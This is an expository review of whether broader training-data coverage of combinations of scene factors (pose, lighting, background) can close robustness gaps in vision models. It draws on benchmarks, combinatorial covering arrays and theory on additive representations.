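# Whether data coverage can close robustness gaps in vision models under compositional scene changes

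## What compositional scene changes are and how the gap is measured

A vision model is a program that learns from example images to name, describe or locate what is in an image. It may do as well as a person on images similar to its training images, but it often does worse when the scene changes, even if the change wouldn't confuse a person. One proposed remedy is to train on more varied scenes. Whether that can work depends on how many ways the properties of a scene can combine, and how many of those combinations a model must be trained on before it can handle the rest.

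A *factor* is a property of the scene that can vary on its own, such as viewpoint, lighting or background, and a *combination* is one choice of value for every factor. A *compositional scene change* alters two or more factors at once, usually to values that are each familiar from training. For example, a photo of a jeep from the side, in daylight, on a road could be retaken from above, which changes only the viewpoint, or from above at dusk beside a lake, which changes all three factors. The training images may include views from above, evening light and lakes, but no picture that combines them.

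In *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022) rendered about 7 million images from 3D models of 54 kinds of object, 50 of each, set against photographic backgrounds. They varied pose, position, size, lighting colour and background, singly, in pairs and all together. Eleven vision models trained on one usual value per factor recognised 82.7% of new objects at those usual values. When only the pose was unfamiliar, accuracy fell by 50.0 percentage points on average. Changing only one of the other factors lowered it by 22.1 points for background, 20.2 for size, 6.4 for position and 3.2 for lighting colour. Each drop is a *robustness gap*, meaning performance on familiar scenes minus performance on changed ones.

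Accuracy falls further when several changes occur together. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, tested 38 networks on rendered objects that they turned and shrank. Turning an object about a single axis lowered accuracy by between 14.5 and 45.5 points, while turning it about three axes and shrinking it lowered accuracy by between 24.5 and 78.2. For most networks, multiplying accuracy on turned objects by accuracy on small ones predicted accuracy on objects that were both. A network that is right 90% of the time on turned objects and 80% on small ones would thus be right 72% of the time on objects that are both. If the rule held for ten factors at 90% each, accuracy would fall to 35%, but Abbas and Deny tested it with only two. They also shrank objects almost to the limit of what they themselves could recognise, so some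 of the loss may come from the images rather than the networks.

### Coverage and the number of images

*Combination coverage* is the share of all possible combinations that appears in the training data. A small grid shows how this differs from the number of images. Each value in the grid appears in two training combinations. This follows the layout in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025), where each value appears in a fixed number of training combinations.

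| | square | circle | triangle | star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | seen | seen | | |
| **blue** | | seen | seen | |
| **green** | | | seen | seen |
| **yellow** | seen | | | seen |

Training includes every colour and every shape, but only 8 of the 16 cells, so coverage is 50%. If each shape can appear at 8 positions and 12 rotations, there are 96 images per cell and 768 in all. Photographing everything again against three more backgrounds would increase the dataset fourfold, to 3,072 images, but coverage would still be 50%, with no red star in the set. Full coverage would take only 16 images, one for each cell.

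A coverage figure also depends on which factors are counted. Counting the four backgrounds as a factor gives a grid of 64 cells. The original 768 images are unchanged, but because they all share one background, they now cover 8 of the 64 cells, or 12.5%.

Uselis and colleagues tested whether more images can make up for missing combinations of colour and shape. They trained a standard image-recognition network on 3 of the 9 combinations in a three-by-three grid, then gave it up to four times as many images of the same 3. The extra images did not make up for the missing combinations, on which accuracy stayed 60 to 80 points lower than on those in training. This is the harshest possible setting, because each colour appeared with only one shape, so the network could not learn from any number of such images whether a label referred to the colour or the shape.

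### Two gaps under one name

A robustness gap can have two sources, which papers often conflate. The *unseen-value gap* is the drop in accuracy when a factor takes a value that is rare or absent in training, such as an upside-down jeep for a model trained only on upright ones. The *unseen-combination gap* arises when the values are all familiar but their combination is new. It equals accuracy on combinations present in training minus accuracy on held-out combinations of the same values. Correct performance on these held-out combinations is called *compositional generalisation*. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that has trained on yellow apples and green bananas and should recognise a green apple.

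A model can handle unseen combinations of properties well and still fail on values outside its training range. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained image generators from scratch on simple shapes and measured whether each generated picture had the requested properties. One model learned position and size from 75% of the possible pairings. It drew the right size 99.7% of the time on pairings it had never seen, so its unseen-combination gap for size was practically zero. It drew the right size 21.8% of the time when asked for sizes outside the training range.

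Another of their models learned position and shape from 25% of the pairings. It drew the right shape every time for those pairings but only 12.9% of the time for new ones. It had trained on all four shapes, so the 87-point drop is entirely an unseen-combination gap. These models generate images rather than recognise them, so the figures may not carry over to recognition models, but the distinction between unseen combinations and unseen elements still applies.

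The failures also differ in cause. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) separates failures on under-represented values from reliance on spurious links between factors. Sarkar built both problems into one training set of simple shapes, in which only a narrow range of orientations appeared and each shape always appeared at its own horizontal position. A model can do well on such data by relying on the shape's position, but it then fails when the shape moves. Accuracy on balanced test images was 49.9%. Sarkar prescribes a wider spread of values to fix the first problem and pairs of images that differ in only one factor to fix the second.

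New combinations also differ in how far they are from the training data. A model might be tested on a small blue cube. If it trained on small blue balls, large blue cubes and small red cubes, it has seen every pair of these properties and only the combination of all three is new. The test is harder if the model never saw a blue cube of any size. Camposampiero and colleagues grade tests by how many factor values, such as "small" or "blue", a test image shares with its nearest training image. They trained more than 5,000 models on six datasets to see whether this overlap affects accuracy. No model did well when the values were new, and nearly all were perfect on familiar combinations. Between these extremes, accuracy mostly rose with the overlap. Results on "unseen combinations" in two papers can therefore come from tests of very different difficulty.

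Sorting failures in this way requires knowing the factors of every training image. Nobody knows these factors for ordinary photographs, so *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (2025) uses rendered scenes, where the researcher sets each factor. These scenes are less realistic, and even the most complex are plainer than a real street or kitchen.

### The models and the ways of testing them

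An image classifier converts a picture's pixels into a long list of numbers, called *features*, uses them to compute a score for each label on a fixed list, and outputs the label with the highest score. A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes a picture and a written question and answers in text, usually by feeding image features to a language model along with the words. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their captions, falls between the two. It scores how well a sentence fits a picture, so it can act as a classifier for any list of labels.

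Current VLMs still have robustness gaps, but the gaps vary widely in size. In *RoboStressBench*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions about scenes before and after edits to material, viewpoint, lighting or geometry, and the Qwen3.6 family's score fell from 64.3% to 40.1%. In *4MT-VLM* (2026), models could identify a place from the viewpoint they had studied but not when the view turned by 45 degrees or more, and all sixteen scored below people on the turned views. *Lost in Reality* (2026) compares clean figures with real-world images of them, and found that 23 open models lost between 7.6 and 15.0 points while the three strongest closed models lost between 1.6 and 4.4. A large gap therefore seems avoidable, but outsiders do not know what the closed models were trained on, so their small losses cannot be credited to data coverage.

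Most of these models learn in two stages. *Pretraining* on a large general collection, such as the 14 million labelled photographs in the bigger ImageNet dataset, gives the model features that serve many purposes. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller dataset chosen for the task. Fine-tuning can widen the gap even while it raises accuracy on changed scenes, so a gap means little without the two accuracies behind it. When Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned whole models, accuracy on objects at their usual values was 82.7%, against 72.3% when they left the pretrained part alone and trained only a final layer. The average gap was also slightly larger, at 20.4 points against 19.8, and they concluded that fine-tuning hurts robustness. But subtracting the gaps from the accuracies shows that the fine-tuned models were also more accurate on the changed scenes, by 62.3% to 52.5%. A small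 gap can likewise make a weak model look robust. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the InternVL3.5 family lost only 0.1 points under stress, but its accuracy was only 10.0% to begin with.

Training only a final layer also lets researchers examine a model without altering it. They freeze the model's weights, run images through it, record the features and train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to recover one factor from them. If a probe trained on some combinations also works on the others, the features encode that factor in a form that remains usable when the rest of the scene changes.

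Probe results are easy to overinterpret. In *Beyond the Training Cameras*, Ding (2026) used probes on eight frozen models to recover the direction from which a camera views two spheres. The probes were accurate within the range of camera positions in their training data, but so was a small network that received only measurements of the spheres' outlines and shadows, so the probes' accuracy there proved little. Outside that range, the small network's error rose to 63 degrees, while the error of probes on seven of the eight models stayed between 6 and 8 degrees. However, the models' pretraining images may well include views similar to the ones that were new to the probes. A flexible probe can also extract information that the model never uses in its own answers. For this reason, Sarkar measures how much each factor affects a model's errors on the task itself.

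### The claims to be tested

The argument for data is that training on enough combinations of scene factors closes the robustness gap. Uselis and colleagues argue that models learn to handle new combinations from diverse training combinations rather than from sheer data volume, and they want datasets built accordingly. "Enough" must mean far fewer than all possible combinations; otherwise, the claim is only that a model can learn what it was trained on. A few combinations could even suffice if the model's internal representation of a scene were a sum of one component per factor.

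The opposing claim is that no feasible dataset can close the gap. Yuille and Liu (2018), in *Deep Nets*, argued that the combinations in real scenes outnumber any dataset, and that the networks of the time would probably never have enough data to learn from, or even to be tested on. They made an exception for constrained domains such as medical images, where the surroundings vary little. The pancreas, for example, is always close to the duodenum. The two claims could therefore both be true, since coverage might close the gap for medical scans but be unachievable for street scenes.

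Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026) proved in *Relational Structural Causal Models* that observing some combinations of objects never determines what happens in others without added assumptions. In their traffic example, each car in the training scenes obeys at most one signal, so the rule "brake if any signal shows 'walk'" fits exactly as well as "brake if an odd number of signals do". When two signals both show "walk" and no pedestrian is crossing, the car brakes with probability 0.8 under the first rule and 0.2 under the second. Their theorem concerns scenes with different objects and relations, not the colour and shape of a single object, but the grid above has the same weakness, because the eight filled cells do not by themselves rule out a model that is wrong in all the empty ones. Whether coverage works therefore depends on what networks tend to learn from it, so it has to be tested by experiment.

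The coverage claim would be supported if raising coverage, with the number of images held fixed, shrank the unseen-combination gap to almost nothing long before coverage reached 100%. The gap would have to be measured only on combinations still missing from training, so gains from adding the test combinations to the training data would not count. The result would also have to hold with more factors and in real scenes as well as rendered ones.

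One large gap in one model is weak evidence for the opposing claim, because that model's training data may have had poor coverage. Stronger evidence would be that each added factor multiplies the number of combinations a model needs, or that gaps persist in models whose data already cover as much as anyone can collect. If each factor added only a fixed number of needed combinations, the number of possible scenes would no longer be an objection.

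## How many combinations there are

The best-known argument that no dataset can cover enough of the possible scenes is based on counting possible images. In *Deep Nets*, Yuille and Liu consider a computer program that draws a single object using 13 parameters, including the camera's position, the lighting and the object's texture. If each parameter can take 1,000 values, the program can draw 1,000¹³, or 10³⁹, different images. By comparison, a person who takes in 30 images a second sees about 10⁹ in a year.

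The total grows even faster when a scene contains several objects. Suppose a table has ten places, each either empty or holding one of 100 objects. That allows 101¹⁰ arrangements, or about 10²⁰, without counting changes in camera position or lighting, and every extra place multiplies the total by 101. Objects can also hide parts of one another in a huge number of ways. Yuille and Liu expect this growth to matter most for tasks that involve people acting in video.

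The figure of 1,000 values per parameter is an assumption, and the total depends heavily on it. With 10 values each, the same program can draw 10¹³ images, which is still too many to cover. With 3 values each, it can draw about 1.6 million, fewer than many existing datasets contain.

### The count for one real dataset

On a smaller scale, Ibrahim and colleagues ran tests in which every factor changes, using 11 values each for position, pose, size and lighting colour, and 10 backgrounds. That gives 11 × 11 × 11 × 11 × 10 = 146,410 combinations per object, so covering all of them for their 2,700 objects would take about 395 million images. They sampled 1,000 combinations per object at random, which gave 2.7 million images, or about 0.7% of the total.

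That percentage also depends on the step size. Ibrahim and colleagues used 101 values instead of 11, and 25 backgrounds, when they varied one factor at a time. A full grid of those values and backgrounds would have 2.6 billion combinations per object, nearly 18,000 times as many, although the objects would be no harder to recognise. A set of 1,000 images would cover less than a millionth of that grid.

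### Covering pairs and triples

Software testers have the same problem, because a program with many settings has far too many configurations to try. They usually cover small groups of values instead of whole combinations. *T-way coverage* is the share of all possible groups of *t* values, each from a different factor, that appear in at least one test. Coverage with *t* = 2 is called pairwise coverage, and a set of tests with 100% *t*-way coverage is a *covering array*. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a word processor with ten on/off text effects. These have 1,024 combinations, but 13 tests are enough to include every possible setting of every three effects.

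Few tests are needed because each one covers many groups of factor values at once. An image in the Ibrahim grid has five factor values, which form ten pairs, and the grid has 1,166 pairs in all. Covering every pair takes at least 121 images, because position and pose alone form 11 × 11 = 121 pairs and each image shows only one of those.

A simple recipe shows that 121 images are also enough. Number the values of each factor from 0 to 10, and make one image for every choice of position *a* and pose *b*. Then set the other three factors by these rules, subtracting 11 whenever a result exceeds 10 until it no longer does:

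- size = *a* + *b*
- lighting colour = *a* + 2*b*
- background = *a* + 3*b*

There are only 10 backgrounds, so when the last rule gives 10, any background can be used. Because 11 is prime, the values of any two factors determine *a* and *b*, so every such pair appears in some image. For example, size 5 with lighting colour 9 requires *b* = 4 and *a* = 1, which gives the image with position 1, pose 4 and background 2.

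The table below extends the calculation to larger groups, again for a single object. The third column gives the coverage expected from 1,000 random images, the number Ibrahim and colleagues sampled.

| Group of values | Number of groups | Covered by 1,000 random images | Fewest images that cover all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1,166 | over 99.9% | 121 |
| Triples | 12,584 | about 55% | 1,331 |
| Fours | 67,881 | about 7% | 14,641 |
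| Whole combinations | 146,410 | about 0.7% | 146,410 |

The same 2.7 million images therefore cover almost everything or almost nothing, depending on how many factors a model has to see together.

Covering every pair of values does not always take more images when there are more factors. *On Construction of a Class of Orthogonal Arrays* (2012) sets out a theorem that Bush proved in 1952, by which 121 images can cover all pairs for up to 12 factors of 11 values each. Going from five factors to 12 would make the Ibrahim grid more than 19 million times larger, but 121 images would still cover all pairs. The theorem also applies to the program with 13 parameters. If the 1,000 values per parameter are rounded up to 1,009, the next prime, then 1,009² images, or about 1.02 million, cover every pair. Covering every triple takes about 1.03 billion. Both numbers are far smaller than the program's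 10³⁹ combinations, and web-scale datasets already hold billions of images, though nobody chose those images to fill such an array.

Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues at Bosch applied the method to driving in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*. One scene, in which a child crosses the road in front of a car, had ten factors, such as time of day, fog and the state of the road, and 11,520 combinations. Using a standard tool, they covered all pairs of values with 21 tests and all triples with 73. Their description of roads and lanes had 15 factors and 1.8 trillion combinations, and 420 tests covered all pairs. Adding road friction as a sixteenth factor, with four values, quadrupled the number of combinations, but 420 tests still covered all pairs.

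Ordinary data collection is less efficient. When Gladisch and colleagues picked 21 tests for the crossing scene at random, they missed about 28 of the roughly 320 pairs, and covering every pair usually took about 100 random tests. They also checked Cityscapes, a set of street photographs, for pairs of labels such as "bus" and "tunnel", counting each label as either present or absent. The training photographs covered 89.8% of these pairs, and most of the gaps involved labels that never vary in the dataset, such as the car carrying the camera. But covering these pairs is a much weaker requirement than showing a bus at every angle in every kind of light.

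### What pairwise coverage misses

A set with every pair can still lack the one image that matters. Suppose an object is large or small, the light bright or dim, and the background plain or cluttered. Four images cover all the pairs:

| Size | Light | Background |
|---|---|---|
| large | bright | plain |
| large | dim | cluttered |
| small | bright | cluttered |
| small | dim | plain |

A model that can handle any two difficulties at once, but not all three, passes on all of these images and then fails on a small object in dim light against a cluttered background. In the Ibrahim grid, the 121 images built above contain 1,210 of the 12,584 triples, so they have about a 10% chance of revealing a failure that depends on one particular triple.

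How often three or more factors interact has to be measured, and the results for ordinary software are encouraging. In a NASA database program that Kuhn and colleagues describe, single values triggered 67% of the failures, single values or pairs triggered 93%, and combinations of up to three values triggered 98%. No failure in the programs they studied required more than six. Even so, they warn that pairwise testing can miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or more. There is less reason to expect this pattern in a neural network. A program usually fails because a few explicit conditions hold at once, such as low pressure and high volume, whereas a network computes its answer from all the pixels together, and every scene factor affects many of them.

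Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, measured what pairwise testing misses in vision-language models. They damaged photographs in five ways, such as blurring, and the questions about them in another five, such as typing errors, each at four strengths, and tested all 400 joint conditions. Two models from the Qwen family answered several hundred questions correctly in every test that damaged only the photograph or only the question. Yet the models failed on 26% and 29% of those questions under at least one joint condition. A pairwise covering array of 25 conditions found 53% to 57% of these vulnerable questions. With the same number of tests, starting with the strongest damage found 65% to 68%, and an order learned from other models' failures found about 80%. Blur and typing errors are not scene factors, so the rates may differ for viewpoint or lighting.

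How well coverage predicts errors also depends on which factors are used to measure it. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how much ink it has, and which of 25 regions it falls in when a second network compresses the image to two numbers. At a rotation of 45 degrees, accuracy was 18% on images with at least one pair of values missing from training and 49% on images whose pairs had all appeared. Pairwise coverage therefore helped predict errors, but even with every pair covered, accuracy was only about half the 99% the network had scored on upright digits. When Cody and colleagues left out the fourth factor, the only one that changes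 much as a digit turns, coverage and errors were no longer related.

Covering arrays were designed for testing, where a fault only has to appear once to be noticed. A network may need many examples of a combination before it learns anything from it, as Gladisch and colleagues caution about their own method. The 121 images are the fewest that can show every pair, but training might take many times more.

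### Whether a model needs the combinations

There are too many combinations for anyone to collect them all. This would guarantee that a model fails if it needed to see every combination, but for some tasks a learner clearly doesn't. For example, there are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers, more than the images in the rendering example, and a child who has learned to carry can add any pair after a few dozen exercises.

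Yuille and Liu accept this. They expect that a model that represents objects as parts, with rules for combining them, could learn from a limited dataset and still handle an exponential number of scenes. They cite the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots, on which such models did well and standard networks did much worse. Their case against networks therefore depends on a second premise, that the networks of 2018 stored something like a dictionary of image patterns and could fill in between those patterns but not go far beyond them. The size of the grid is not evidence for this premise, which is about how networks learn.

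Rules can exclude combinations that cannot occur, but each rule makes little difference to a total of 10³⁹. In the crossing scene, Gladisch and colleagues assumed that a wet or icy road always shows reflections, which removed 2,304 of the 11,520 combinations, or a fifth. It would take about 310 such rules, each removing a fifth of the remaining combinations, to reduce 10³⁹ to a billion. Combinations that are merely rare have to stay in, because some of them matter most. Yuille and Liu give the example of a baby sitting in the road, which driving datasets almost never contain.

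Other combinations differ only in ways irrelevant to the task. Unfamiliar lighting colours lowered the models' scores by just 3.2 points in the tests by Ibrahim and colleagues. If a model could ignore lighting colour, the grid would shrink from 146,410 combinations to 13,310. But ten of the 13 parameters in the rendering example would have to be irrelevant for the total to fall to a billion. Which parameters are irrelevant also depends on the task, and colour matters to a model that has to read traffic lights.

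The argument is stronger for testing than for training, but only for tests meant to find rare failures. A random sample of 1,000 images gives a model's average accuracy to within about three percentage points, whether the grid has 146,410 combinations or 10³⁹. But if the model fails on one combination in 10,000, a sample of that size has a 90% chance of containing no failures. For self-driving cars and cancer diagnosis, Yuille and Liu want tests that look for the worst cases instead of the average. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) describes one way to do this in simulated driving. The method uses covering arrays for factors with a few distinct values and an automated search for failures along the continuous ones.

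The most serious objection is that a model probably doesn't need to see every step of those continuous factors. Turning an object full circle in 1,000 steps moves it about a third of a degree at a time, and a model that recognises a chair at 40 and 41 degrees will almost certainly recognise it at 40.36. The steps that matter are the ones a model needs in order to fill in the rest. There could be ten or fewer, and the number may differ between models and between factors. Yuille and Liu describe a sofa detector that scored a perfect 1.0 from one direction with the camera raised by 30 degrees, and 0.1 from the same direction at 60 degrees. They suspect that its training images favoured certain viewpoints. If those images included no high views, the detector had nothing above 60 degrees to interpolate from, and the result would be weak evidence of how closely spaced the training views need to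 be.

Even if a model can interpolate between ten well-spaced values of each factor, 13 factors still make 10¹³ combinations. If its internal representation were a sum of one component per factor, it would have only 130 components to learn, one for each value.

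## When a few combinations could be enough in theory

Taken together, a model's features for an image form a vector. In an *additive representation*, the vector for a combination is the sum of one vector for each factor value in it. For a combination *c* with the values *c*₁ to *c*ₖ, the formula is

u(*c*) = u(*c*₁) + u(*c*₂) + … + u(*c*ₖ).

Papers often call such a representation *linearly factored*. In it, red always adds the same vector, whether the object is a square or a circle, near or far.

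This lets us work out the features of a combination that never appeared in training. Suppose a model has only two features, and its vectors are (4, 4) for a red square, (6, 1) for a red circle and (1, 5) for a blue square. Changing the square from red to blue lowers the first number by 3 and raises the second by 1. The same change must turn a red circle into a blue one, so the vector for a blue circle is (3, 2). In general, blue circle = red circle + blue square − red square.

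The separate vectors for red, blue, square and circle remain unknown, because adding (1, 1) to both colours and subtracting it from both shapes would leave all four sums unchanged. This freedom slightly reduces the number of quantities to learn. The grid from Ibrahim and colleagues, with four factors of 11 values and one of 10, has 54 values, each with its own vector. Vectors can be shifted between the five factors in four independent ways, which leaves 50 independent quantities. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, prove the general formula of 1 + *k*(*n* − 1) for *k* factors with *n* values each.

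Fifty images could therefore determine the features of all 146,410 combinations. One would be a reference image, and each of the other 49 would change a single value in it. The fifty images contain only 206 of the grid's 1,166 pairs of values, so an exactly additive representation needs even less than pairwise coverage.

The saving shrinks quickly if factors interact, as when a shadow depends on both the lighting and the pose. Giving every pair of values its own extra vector raises the number of independent quantities from 50 to 1,010, and adding one for every triple raises it to 10,410.

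### Two combinations per value

Uselis and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a guarantee about learning. Their Proposition 4.1 concerns two factors with *n* values each and a model whose representation is already additive. Under its assumptions, two training combinations per value are enough to learn a linear classifier that labels every unseen combination correctly. Such a classifier scores each label by a weighted sum of the features. In one of their datasets, which has 60 animals and 60 backgrounds, 120 of the 3,600 combinations (3.3%) would be enough.

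The proof has three steps, which the 4 by 4 grid of colours and shapes from earlier can illustrate. The first is to average the features over all training images of one combination, such as the red squares. These images differ in position and rotation, but if every combination has the same mix of positions and rotations, those factors add the same constant to every average. Apart from that constant, the average for red squares is the vector for red plus the vector for square.

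Each training combination gives one equation, and the second step is to solve these equations. The grid gives eight equations for eight unknown vectors. The proof treats all eight equations as independent, although the last follows from the other seven. The conclusion still holds, because the only remaining freedom is to add the same vector to every colour and subtract it from every shape, which leaves each sum unchanged. For example, the missing red star is red square − yellow square + yellow star.

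The last step is to build a classifier that ignores every direction in which shape moves the features and reads the colour from what is left. This is possible if no mixture of colour differences equals a mixture of shape differences. It takes at least 2*n* − 1 features, or 119 for the animals and backgrounds. Uselis and colleagues note that the assumption about mixtures can fail as the number of values grows.

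### Two unconnected blocks

As worded, the proposition asks only for two combinations per value. The following training set meets that condition, and its coverage is 50%, the same as in the earlier grid:

| | square | circle | triangle | star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | seen | seen | | |
| **blue** | seen | seen | | |
| **green** | | | seen | seen |
| **yellow** | | | seen | seen |

Yet the guarantee fails here. Adding any vector *d* to red and blue and subtracting it from square and circle leaves all eight training sums unchanged, because *d* cancels out in the upper block and does not appear in the lower one. But the vector for a red star changes by *d*, which the training data do not determine. The training images of red or blue objects are exactly those of squares or circles, so the training data cannot show whether the two blocks differ because of colour or because of shape.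 A classifier could be perfect on all eight combinations and still label a red star green.

The proof avoids this case by using a layout in which each colour shares one shape with the next, and the last colour shares one with the first. The proposition therefore holds for this layout, which the experiments in the 2025 paper also use, but not for every training set with two combinations per value.

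With two factors, the training combinations are enough when they connect all the values. If each combination is a link between its colour and its shape, there must be a path from every value to every other. Seven links can connect four colours and four shapes. For example, the top row and left column of the grid connect them all, even though three of the colours and three of the shapes appear only once. So two combinations per value are neither always enough nor always necessary. Adding a single red star to the two blocks would also connect them.

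In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) give a rule for any number of factors. They write each combination as a list of zeros and ones that marks its values. A model can extend to an unseen combination if that combination's list is a weighted sum of the lists for seen combinations, where the weights add up to 1 and may be negative. They also prove that success is not guaranteed beyond these combinations.

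Their example is Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds on water and land backgrounds. If waterbirds on land are missing, the list for that combination equals landbird on land − landbird on water + waterbird on water. This requires landbirds on water, because a collection with only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land would consist of two unconnected blocks. Ordinary photographs of animals in their habitats could easily have this problem.

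For the theorem, Mahajan and colleagues assume an additive log-probability rather than an additive representation. The log-probability of an image, given its factor values, is a sum of one term per value, plus a constant for each combination. This suits images that must meet several conditions at once, such as showing a landbird and having water behind it. Even when the assumption holds, a classifier trained in the usual way to name the bird and background together learns to give the missing group zero probability, so Mahajan and colleagues correct its scores after training.

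### What ordinary training finds

Proposition 4.1 shows that a correct classifier exists and how to compute it. In practice, a classifier usually learns by gradient descent, which adjusts its weights in small steps to reduce its errors, and this can lead to a different classifier. Suppose a model has these two-feature vectors:

| | square | circle |
|---|---|---|
| **red** | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| **blue** | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |

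The representation is exactly additive, since blue always adds (1, 0) and circle always adds (1, 1). If we train a colour classifier on everything except the red circle, using the usual cross-entropy loss, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. That boundary runs halfway between the red square and the blue square, so anything whose first feature exceeds 0.5 counts as blue. The red circle's first feature is 1, so the classifier mislabels it as blue.

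Subtracting the second feature from the first would classify all four objects correctly, since the result is 0 for both red objects and 1 for both blue ones. Gradient descent doesn't find this classifier because circle moves the features partly in the same direction as blue. If circle added (0, 1) instead, at a right angle to the change for blue, the boundary at 0.5 would be right for all four objects.

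In their 2026 paper, Uselis and colleagues reverse the question and ask what a model's features must be like if ordinary training on part of the grid does succeed. They keep the features fixed, train linear classifiers on different permitted sets of combinations, and set three requirements:

- *Divisibility*: the classifier has a region of feature space for every combination of labels.
- *Transferability*: a classifier trained on any permitted set labels the whole grid correctly.
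- *Stability*: classifiers trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every image.

For factors with two values each, they prove that these requirements force the representation to be additive and the changes caused by different factors to be at right angles, or *orthogonal*. The proof covers two kinds of permitted set. The first is any set with just over half of the combinations (17 of 32 for five factors). The second has a reference combination and, for each factor, one combination that changes only that factor (6 of 32 for five factors).

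The argument is easiest to follow with the smaller sets. If the reference is a red square, only one training image is blue, and it must lie on the edge of the margin. If that blue image is the reference instead, its red counterpart is the only red training image and must lie on the edge of the new margin. Stability requires both sets to give the same boundary. Repeating the argument for every reference shows that all red images lie at one distance from the boundary and all blue images lie at the same distance on the other side, whatever their shape, size or background.

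The widest-margin boundary is also perpendicular to the shortest line between the two classes. A short calculation shows that this line must run from each image to the counterpart that differs only in colour. Changing red to blue therefore always moves the features by the same vector, which makes the representation additive. Changing the shape cannot alter the colour score, so it must move the features at a right angle to the colour change. Conversely, in the same two-value setting, ordinary training on either kind of set succeeds if the representation is additive and orthogonal.

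This proof depends heavily on stability. Without it, each image's features can lie almost anywhere inside the correct region. Uselis and colleagues construct examples in which linear classifiers label every combination correctly, yet the best additive approximation explains as little as 32% of the variation in the features. They call exact stability an idealisation. "Requires" in their title thus applies to models that meet a very strict standard, and a model could label every new combination correctly without an additive representation.

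A further result is that a model needs at least *k* features to label every combination of *k* factors correctly with linear classifiers, however many values each factor has. For example, two features are too few for three two-valued factors. Each classifier draws one straight line across a plane, and three lines divide the plane into at most seven regions, which is fewer than the eight combinations. For the 13-parameter rendering program described earlier, this minimum is only 13 features, and the pretrained models in the paper have between 384 and 1,280.

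If each classifier must give one fixed score when its value is present and another when it is absent, the minimum number of features rises to 1 + *k*(*n* − 1) for *k* factors with *n* values each. With 13 factors, that is 118 features for ten values each and 12,988 for 1,000 values each.

### Objects that hide one another

Images are rarely additive, because one object can cover part of another. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, prove a guarantee that allows for this. In their model of an image, a separate function draws each component, such as a small coloured shape, and a *composition function* then combines the drawings, for example by placing one in front of the other.

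If a model uses the same composition function as the real process and fits the training images perfectly, it will also be right on new combinations, as long as the training set includes every version of each component and its combinations together reveal each component fully. For example, if two shapes always sit in nearly the same place, the front one keeps hiding the same part of the back one. The training set needs images with the front shape in enough different places for every pixel of the back shape to be visible at least once. So the number of combinations needed also depends on how the components interact, even when the model already has the right composition function.

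The built-in rule made a large difference in their experiments. They trained networks to draw two shapes from a description of their properties, and in every training image at least one of the shapes was in a fixed standard form. They measured performance with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average image. An ordinary network scored 0.948 on images like those in training but −0.50 across all combinations. A network with the composition function built in scored 0.957 and 0.951. Both networks trained on the same combinations, so the ordinary network's failure was not due to missing information. When the training images were drawn at random from all combinations, the ordinary network scored 0.931.

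### When compositional features are not enough

A model cannot solve some tasks even when it starts with well-organised features. In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) study *kernel models*, which keep their features fixed and learn only how to weigh them. These models approximate neural networks whose features barely change during training. Lippl and Stachenfeld assume features in which the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share, so a red circle is as similar to a red square as to a blue circle.

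They prove that, on a new combination, such a model's output is a sum of one term for each component and one for each group of components that appeared together in training. With two components, the pair is new, so only the two single-component terms remain. The model can fit any training data, but it can generalize to new combinations only on tasks whose answers are sums of this kind.

A model cannot judge whether two items belong to the same group by adding a separate term for each item. Let A and B belong to one group, and D and E to another. The matching pairs A–B and D–E should score high, and the mismatched pairs A–E and D–B should score low. But if each score is the sum of a term for the first item and a term for the second, the two matching scores have the same total as the two mismatched ones. No choice of terms can then make both matching scores higher than both mismatched ones,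 and more training data doesn't change this for pairs that are still missing.

When scenes vary in three or more factors, each pair of factor values seen in training can contribute its own term to a model's output. These terms can let the model handle some tasks in which one factor determines which of the others matters. Pairwise coverage can therefore help a model learn, as well as help testers find faults.

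Lippl and Stachenfeld also found two ways for models to fail on tasks that they could in principle solve. In the first, a *memorisation leak*, the model's training answers depend partly on terms specific to the exact pairs it saw. Those terms vanish on new combinations, so the predictions shrink. In one example, two items each have a hidden value from −4 to 4, and the model must output the sum. It trains on the 17 of 81 pairs in which at least one item has the value 0. If the features represent each item with a weight of 0.4 and the pair with 0.2, the output on new pairs is only two-thirds of the correct sum.

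Their formula shows how coverage changes the leak. The share of the correct sum is *m* = *pS* / (1 + (*p* − 2)*S*), where *S* is the weight of a single item, here 0.4, and *p* is the number of values that appear with every other value in training. Raising *p* from 1 to 3 increases coverage from 17 to 45 pairs and *m* from 67% to 86%. With *p* = 5, coverage is 65 pairs and *m* is 91%. More coverage reduces the error, but the error disappears only if the features give the pair no weight. Shrinkage matters most when the answer is a quantity, such as a distance, because a yes-or-no answer that depends only on the sign of the score would stay the same.

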